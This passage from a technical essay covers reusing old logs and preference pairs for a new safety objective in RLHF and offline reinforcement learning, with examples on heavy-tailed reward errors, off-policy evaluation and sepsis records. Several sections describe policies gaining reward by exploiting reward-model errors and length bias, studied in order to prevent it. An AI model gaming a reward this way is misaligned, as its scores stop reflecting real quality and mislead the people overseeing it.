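Unlike ordinary cost labels, preference pairs can show only that one response is safer than another, not that either is safe enough. If every response to a prompt became equally more dangerous, people would still make the same choices between them. Latham and Moharrami's threshold therefore needs a separately calibrated zero point. A company can avoid this by requiring a stated improvement over the base model instead. That is a different objective, and it depends only on differences in safety, so the same pairs can be adequate for it even when they are inadequate for an absolute threshold.

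The guarantee assumes that the base policy gives every response some probability, that both rewards are linear in known features, and that differences between responses cover all feature directions. Under these assumptions, the basic algorithm can miss the safety threshold by roughly the error in the estimated safety reward, plus a term that shrinks as the search continues. A cautious version tightens the threshold by that error. Its policy meets the true threshold with high probability but is somewhat less helpful. If the algorithm cannot certify that any policy meets the tightened threshold, it stops without returning one. Both versions apply the threshold to the average over prompts, so a policy can meet it and still respond dangerously to a particular prompt.

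Latham and Moharrami tried the method on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with about 74,000 training pairs labelled for both safety and helpfulness. They maximized safety while requiring the policy to close 70 percent of the gap in helpfulness between the base policy and the most helpful choice. The estimated safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60, and the average shortfall in helpfulness fell from 0.24 to 0.0006. On about 7,000 test pairs, the safety score was again −1.60 and there was no shortfall.

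This result is weak evidence about safety, because the scores came from the learned reward models and the policy only chose between the two recorded responses to each prompt. If both were dangerous, the policy had no safe option. The theory also does not explain the result, because the fitted reward weights had a norm of about 116, which makes the basic error bound vacuous, and the experiment used a search rule that the theorem does not cover.

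### Errors in the tail of the reward

The KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it can fail if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. They split the learned reward into true utility and error. If the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are not exponentially rare, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in utility.

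For example, suppose the probability of an error larger than t is 1/t³ under the base policy. A new policy raises that probability to 1/t and otherwise behaves as before. The average reward rises by at least about 1, and the entire increase comes from error.

| Size of error, t | Probability, base policy | Probability, new policy | KL divergence | Rényi divergence of order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
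| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 | 6.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in a million | 0.00003 | 13.8 |

The larger the error that the policy exploits, the less often it has to do so, and the smaller the KL penalty becomes.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy-tailed rewards in the two open reward models they examined. Rewards for 16,000 responses from a Llama model looked light-tailed. A search for responses with extreme rewards found only modest rewards, on responses the Llama model would almost never have produced. They also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, weakening the penalty for diverging from the original model allows utility to grow without limit, though they doubted that real errors are independent. The formal problem with heavy tails does not arise if the reward is bounded.

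Researchers have since looked for better penalties. One is the *Rényi divergence* of order 2, shown in the last column of the table, which is the logarithm of the average squared ratio π/π₀ under the base policy. Squaring heavily penalizes a large increase in a rare response's probability, so this penalty grows while the KL divergence vanishes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that limiting a Rényi divergence also limits how far the reward can inflate, for a family of heavy tails somewhat thinner than the one in the example. In their experiments, a Rényi penalty kept the learned reward closer to the true one than a KL penalty did, both with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with responses constructed to fool the reward model.

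*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts how cautiously it selects a response to each prompt. It estimates the shape of the reward's upper tail from the sampled responses, then uses that estimate to move between ordinary best-of-N and a more pessimistic rule. Because the rewards are bounded, a "heavy" tail here means that many responses score close to the maximum, where a high score is weak evidence of quality. The bound on the loss also depends on how well the base policy covers the best policy, so caution can't make up for good responses that the base policy doesn't produce.

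Another approach is to make the reward model itself cautious. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), an ordinary reward model produced much better policies with a KL penalty than without one, but a deliberately pessimistic reward model produced better policies without the penalty. This could help with a new safety objective, because a KL penalty also discourages safe responses that the base model rarely gives.

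*Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that errors among high-reward responses cause most of the damage, and that ranking those responses correctly is enough to guide training. When a new objective favours responses that the old policy rarely wrote, the old dataset has the fewest comparisons among high-reward responses, so it is a poor source for learning to rank them accurately.

A reward model can also learn the wrong reason for a preference. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents the learned reward as a mixture of true acceptability and an irrelevant feature that people happened to favour. It gives an example in which the reward predicts acceptability in the training data, yet optimizing the reward makes responses less acceptable. Length is a well-known feature of this kind. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*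 (2025) notes that people tend to prefer longer responses and that reward models learn this preference. Such a model would give a short question about other medicines a lower score because of its length, even after relabelling.

### When the safety rules change

A developer whose safety rules change can relabel old pairs, generate new responses or write the rules down and train from them.

Relabelling works well for a rule about tone, for example, if the old pairs include both friendly and judgmental refusals. It does little for the painkiller rule, because 9,980 of the 10,000 pairs contain no useful contrast. The responses in open preference datasets also typically come from outdated or mismatched models, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, so relabelling them covers mistakes that the current model may no longer make and misses its new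 ones.

Generating new responses directly supplies the missing contrast. If the developer adds the new rule to the prompt and the model then asks about other medicines 30 percent of the time, a thousand new pairs would contain about 420 useful comparisons instead of two. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining reward models on updated human feedback slows the exploitation of their errors, although each further round helps less.

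Written rules let developers update a safety policy without commissioning a new set of human labels. In Mu and colleagues' Rule Based Rewards, which OpenAI described in 2024, a language model checks each new response against short statements, such as whether a refusal is judgmental. Training adds a weighted sum of the results to an ordinary helpfulness reward. When the policy changes, developers rewrite the statements and adjust the weights. Models were scored on how often they avoided unsafe content and how often they answered acceptable requests. The model trained with rules scored 97.1 out of 100, compared with 91.7 for the model trained on human safety labels, which lost points mainly because it refused about 15 percent of acceptable requests.

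OpenAI later trained its reasoning models on the text of its safety policies, a method it calls deliberative alignment. A model first writes responses with the relevant policy in its prompt, and another model, also given the policy, selects the good ones. Training on those responses without the policy in the prompt teaches the model to recall and apply the policy. When the rules change, the policy text has to be revised and new responses generated, but people don't have to write examples.

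In 2025, OpenAI changed its safety training objective for GPT-5. Earlier models had learned mainly to either comply with a request or refuse it. The new training rewards the most helpful response that stays within the safety policy, which may be a partial or general answer. Preference pairs that compare full answers with refusals contain few such responses, so relabelling them would give a reward model little evidence about how much detail is safe.

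## Testing old data against a new objective, and what to add

A company with an old log and a new safety objective may want to know whether the log is adequate before training anything. The single-policy coefficient C\* would largely answer this, but the company doesn't know the best policy for the new objective or which states that policy would visit. Miyaguchi (2024), in *Worst-Case Offline Reinforcement Learning with Arbitrary Data Support*, notes that the coefficient is hard to estimate and that real logs easily violate the coverage condition, for example because records are censored or the behaviour policy was under unknown constraints.

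### Finding a good policy without being able to verify it

*On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) gives an example with three actions. The log contains only the first, which always earns nothing. There are three possible cases for the other actions: neither earns anything, only the second earns 1, or only the third earns 1. In the first case, the log covers a best action and C\* is 1. In the other two, C\* is infinite, but the log is the same in all three cases.

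Even when a log covers the best policy, the learner may be unable to tell that it does. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano (2022), in *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning*, call a method *verifiable* if it can guarantee, when it stops, that its policy is within ε of the best. In their example, the best action has an average reward of 1 and all the others 1 − 3ε, and the log contains many records of the best action and none of the others. A pessimistic learner finds the best action, but to verify that choice, any method needs on the order of 1/ε² new records of every other action.

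The road log has this problem even under its original objective. When collisions carry no penalty, driving on is best and C\* is 1.01. Driving on earns 0.1 more than slowing, but with 90 records of slowing, the standard error of that difference is about 0.11. If the averages stayed at their true values, the company would need about 280 records of slowing to be 95 percent confident that driving on is better. Stopping earns 0.5 less than driving on, so 11 records of stopping would be enough. The main condition that Wagenmaker and Pacchiano prove sufficient for verification has the same form. The log has to cover every policy to some extent, but worse policies need less coverage.

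A company often needs less than this. To deploy a policy, it may only have to know that the policy's value is above some minimum, even if a better policy exists. Miyaguchi scores each policy by the lowest value it could have in any environment that agrees with the data, which amounts to ending the episode with no further reward when the policy leaves the data. This score exists for any log, whatever its coverage, but it can be too low to be useful, just as the earlier upper bound of 26,000 on the expected cost of stopping was too high.

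### Counting events and actions

The easiest check is to relabel a sample of the log for the new objective and count the relevant events. As before, about 100 events are enough to estimate a rate to within 10 percent. The company also needs to count how often people took each action in situations where those events can happen, because a log with hundreds of close passes at one junction is of little use if every rider there took the same street.

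Random samples are inefficient for this. In the road log, a random sample of 1,000 records has a 35 percent chance of containing no stops. The log already records every action, so the company can find all 10 stops and all 90 records of slowing without labelling anything. It can then label those records and a sample of the rest.

If the new labels measure a proxy, such as close passes instead of collisions, the company should check that the proxy ranks *actions* correctly. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) describes a marketplace that chose among five push notifications by their effect on a same-day signal. Users with a higher signal were more likely to buy something later, but the notifications with the highest signals tended to lead to the fewest purchases. Five notifications are weak evidence, but the team reproduced the effect on public data where it knew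 the right answer.

### Effective sample size

The next check is to train a candidate policy and calculate how much of the log bears on it. If w is each record's weight in the earlier method for reweighting collisions, the *effective sample size* is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

This is roughly how many records the company would need to collect by running the candidate itself to get an equally precise estimate. The table shows the results for the 10,000 records in the road log.

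| Candidate policy | Records with a non-zero weight | Largest weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always drive on | 9,900 | 1.01 | 9,900 |
| Drive on 99%, stop 1% | 9,910 | 10 | 9,174 |
| Drive on 44%, slow 56% | 9,990 | 62 | 290 |
| Always slow | 90 | 111 | 90 |
| Always stop | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |

The estimate for a policy that always stops uses 10 of the 10,000 records. In the third row, nearly every record has a non-zero weight, but the 90 records of slowing dominate the estimate, so counting non-zero weights is not enough. The second row shows a weakness of the effective sample size. It depends on the average weight under the candidate policy, while the concentrability coefficient depends on the largest weight, so a policy can have a high effective sample size even if almost no records support its few most important decisions.

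The result also depends on which candidate policy the company tests. A pessimistic learner tends to choose well-covered actions, so its policy will usually have a large effective sample size. In the earlier example where the learner had to estimate collision probabilities from the log, it chose to drive on, the most dangerous of the three actions, and this check would have given an effective sample size of 9,900. The company should therefore also test policies that experts expect to be safe, such as always stopping, even if training did not produce them.

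The sample shrinks quickly as episodes get longer. If a policy with no randomness picks the logged action 90 percent of the time, independently at each step, it matches about 28 percent of 12-step episodes in full. At 50 percent, it matches one in 4,096.

### The sepsis records

A medical case shows how small the effective sample can be. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained treatment policies on the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, a policy chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if not.

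The team kept the records of 3,855 patients for testing. On average, only 25 of them had received exactly the treatments the learned policy recommended, so only those had a non-zero weight. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients. Gottesman and colleagues call these counts effective sample sizes, but the formula above would give equal or lower numbers.

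The estimates based on so few patients were unreliable. One method ranked giving no treatment above every other policy, because the patients who had received neither treatment were less ill to begin with. A model fitted to the data gave the learned policy a value of about 70, although saving every patient would be worth only about 50 with stays of the usual length. The doctors' policy was worth about 30.

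Learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of those patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so minimal treatment, which was rarely recorded for such patients, looked better. Counting treatments by severity of illness would have revealed this gap in the data.

The doctors were presumably also trying to keep their patients alive, so these problems arose without a change of objective. Some came from information missing from the state. If doctors treat sicker patients more aggressively and the state does not capture how sick they are, treatment will appear to cause deaths. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can confirm that the data include every such factor. The courier firm has the same problem if riders used the canal path only in good weather and nobody recorded the weather.

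They recommend checking the weights, asking clinicians whether the policy makes sense, and evaluating only policies similar to what doctors already do. The last recommendation makes the estimates more reliable, but it rules out the large changes in behaviour that a new safety objective may require.

### Estimating a policy's value

*Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) defines *off-policy evaluation* as estimating a policy's value from data that a different policy collected, without deploying it. One approach reweights the records. Another, the *direct method*, fits a model of the outcomes and averages its predictions. The *doubly robust* method combines the two. For a single decision with cost c, its estimate is

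$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\hat q(\pi)+w_i\bigl(c_i-\hat q(a_i)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where q̂(a) is the predicted cost of an action and q̂(π) is the average prediction over the policy's actions. The second term corrects the model's errors on the recorded actions. With enough data, the estimate is accurate if either the model or the weights are right. For a policy that always stops, however, the correction still comes from only ten records.

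Each estimate needs an interval, but even a narrow interval can miss the true value. Lee and colleagues compared methods on about 10,000 real recommendations from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop, where the policy's true click rate was 0.420 percent. The direct method gave a 95 percent interval of 0.438 to 0.474 percent, which excludes the true rate. The reweighting and standard doubly robust methods gave intervals about 20 times as wide that contained it. The direct method's interval reflected the variation between samples but not the errors in its model. Lee and colleagues conclude that offline checks can rule out a candidate, but only a live test can confirm one.

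### Choosing an evaluation method

Longer problems also require choosing an evaluation method. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* that the variance of reweighting can grow exponentially with episode length, while the alternatives have their own settings, such as the size of a neural network. Companies use these methods to tune their training algorithms, but then have nothing to tune the evaluation methods with.

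Choosing the value function with the smallest squared one-step errors on held-out records can favour the wrong one. Suppose the first state leads with equal probability to A, which gives a reward of 0, or B, which gives a reward of 2. The correct values are 1 for the first state, 0 for A and 2 for B. Their squared errors total 1 per episode, because the outcome always differs from the first prediction by 1. A wrong candidate that values the first state at 1, A at 0.5 and B at 1.5 has a total of only 0.5.

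Liu, Zhao and colleagues' method, LSTD-Tournament, does not square the errors. It scores each candidate Q_i by

$$\max_k\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}Q_k(s_t,a_t)\bigl(Q_i(s_t,a_t)-r_t-\gamma Q_i(s'_t,\pi)\bigr)\right|$$

and chooses the lowest score, where Q_i(s′,π) is the average value of the policy's actions in the next state. The correct candidate's errors cancel on average whatever they are multiplied by, so in the example its score tends to zero and the wrong candidate's does not.

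The team tested this on the simulated Hopper robot, using 3,200 recorded steps and 15 candidate value functions from simulators with different gravity or noise. LSTD-Tournament was the most reliable method. Other methods sometimes beat it but failed badly when the true environment changed. For most methods, errors grew as less of the data came from the policy being evaluated.

Newer methods still depend on coverage. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, October 2026) introduced a method with an average error of 1.78 on the main Hopper tests, compared with 2.46 for the better version of LSTD-Tournament. With poor coverage, the errors were 5.26 and 6.50, respectively. On a harder benchmark with four simulated robots, both methods had an average error of about 0.6 times the difference between the best and worst policies. Some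 of that error may come from the candidates, since a selection method cannot do better than the best candidate available. Still, errors this large would often leave a company unable to tell a good policy from a mediocre one.

### Retraining with altered rewards

The company can also retrain on the same records with all the rewards set to zero or to random numbers, as in the estimate of positive data bias described earlier. Without deploying the resulting policies, it can compare their choices in the recorded situations with those of the policy trained on the correct safety labels. If the choices nearly always agree, the labels are having little effect.

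In the road log with a collision penalty of 100,000, setting the rewards to zero changes a pessimistic learner's choice only if the learner is given the collision probabilities from another source. If it has to estimate them from the log, it drives on whether or not the rewards are set to zero, and more accurate labels for the same records would not help.

### Collecting the missing records

Once the road company knows which action lacks records, it can have its cars take that action deliberately. It needs 90 more stops to reduce the standard error of the reward for stopping from 0.32 to 0.1. Collecting them will take about 90,000 decisions if the cars keep driving as before, but only 90 if the company tells them to stop, which loses 45 in schedule reward. This assumes that the missing action is safe to try, which is true of stopping but not of swerving onto the pavement.

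Wagenmaker and Pacchiano prove that combining an old log with targeted data collection can be better than using either alone. In their example, the log has enough data to find the best action in one state, where the differences between actions are small. In another state the differences are large, but the log contains only one of the three actions. If the target error is 0.01 and constants are ignored, a learner that uses only the log can lose about 0.1, one that uses only new data needs about 10,000 episodes, and their algorithm, which uses both, needs about 1,600 new episodes.

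Li, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning*, show how the amount of new data depends on the size of the gap. They define a *partial* coefficient, C\*(σ), which ignores badly covered decisions as long as they make up at most a share σ of the best policy's decisions. If G is the set of state-action pairs that remain at each step, then

$$C^{*}(\sigma)=\min_{G}\;\max_{h,\,(s,a)\in G_h}\frac{d^{*}_h(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h}\sum_{(s,a)\notin G_h}d^{*}_h(s,a)\le\sigma.$$

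When the log misses a small part of what the best policy does, C\* is infinite but C\*(σ) can be close to 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their algorithm comes within ε of the best policy if

$$N_{\text{old}}+N_{\text{new}}\ge\frac{H^3S\,C^{*}(\sigma)}{\varepsilon^2}\quad\text{and}\quad N_{\text{new}}\ge\frac{H^3SA\,\min\{H\sigma,1\}}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Without any existing data, learning takes about H³SA/ε² episodes. Hσ is the average number of uncovered decisions the best policy makes per episode. If the courier firm's new best policy meets an uncovered junction in one delivery out of ten, the firm needs about a tenth as many new deliveries as it would without the log, provided the log is large enough to meet the first condition. If every delivery includes one such junction, the bound guarantees no saving, even if the log fully covers the other eleven junctions.

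The algorithm spends a third of the new episodes learning where different policies lead, a third imitating the policies behind the log, and a third exploring what the log lacks. A pessimistic learner then trains on the combined data. The reward is needed only at this last stage, so the same data can be reused if the objective changes later. The algorithm also finds the best value of σ automatically, but the company does not know σ and cannot calculate from the bound when it has collected enough data.

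Wagenmaker and Pacchiano's algorithm verifies its result, and the extra coverage this requires is part of the reason it may need more data. Both this algorithm and the one from Li, Zhan and colleagues are hard to use on large problems. The first has to examine a huge list of policies. The second is designed for problems with few enough states to list, and its guarantee holds only above a high minimum amount of data.

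A simpler method works with neural networks. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) train an ordinary online algorithm on batches that are half old data and half new. They also normalize the network's internal signals, which stops it from assigning extreme values to unfamiliar actions. On some simulated tasks, the method performed up to 2.5 times as well as earlier ones. The old data ranged from a few expert demonstrations to large amounts of poor behaviour. The company would first have to relabel its old data for the new objective. The algorithm also learns which actions are bad by trying them, so the method needs a setting where early mistakes are acceptable.

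### Simulators and written knowledge

A simulator can supply dangerous actions without anyone taking them, as in PROCO's generated violations. But it must accurately predict what follows those actions, and the log contains the least evidence about that. Liu, Zhao and colleagues note that simulators of complex systems have many settings that prior knowledge alone cannot determine. A company can choose settings that reproduce its log, but two simulators that both do so can still predict different outcomes for an action missing from it. Simulation is therefore most useful when the missing outcomes follow well-understood rules, such as how far a car travels while braking. It is less reliable for predicting how other drivers react.

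The easiest remedy is usually to add written knowledge, such as the earlier assumption that a stopped car does not drive into others. If the log cannot be used to test that assumption, a modest amount of targeted data collection can check it. If stopped cars were involved in a collision once in 1,000 stops, 3,000 deliberate stops would have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one collision.

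### When to abandon the old data

If the old records are accurate and need no new labels, keeping them has little downside. In theory, they need not slow learning, since Wagenmaker and Pacchiano prove that their algorithm does essentially no worse with useless old data than a comparable method does without any. Simpler methods may not have this protection. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano point out that the guarantee for Hy-Q, a 2022 method that mixes old and new data, can be much worse than the guarantee for starting from scratch when the old data covers the best policy poorly.

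All these results assume that an action has the same consequences now as when the log was made. If the city has rebuilt its junctions, records of old deliveries through them may be misleading, and the firm should drop those records even if there are many. It should also drop records of actions that people chose using information that the log does not contain and the firm cannot recover.

New data can also be cheaper than relabelled old data. In the earlier painkiller example, the company needed about 500 labels to get each useful comparison from old preference pairs, but only about 2.4 with on-policy pairs from a model that had the new rule in its prompt. The company should therefore generate new pairs rather than relabel old ones, unless generating and labelling a new pair costs more than about 200 times as much as relabelling an old one.
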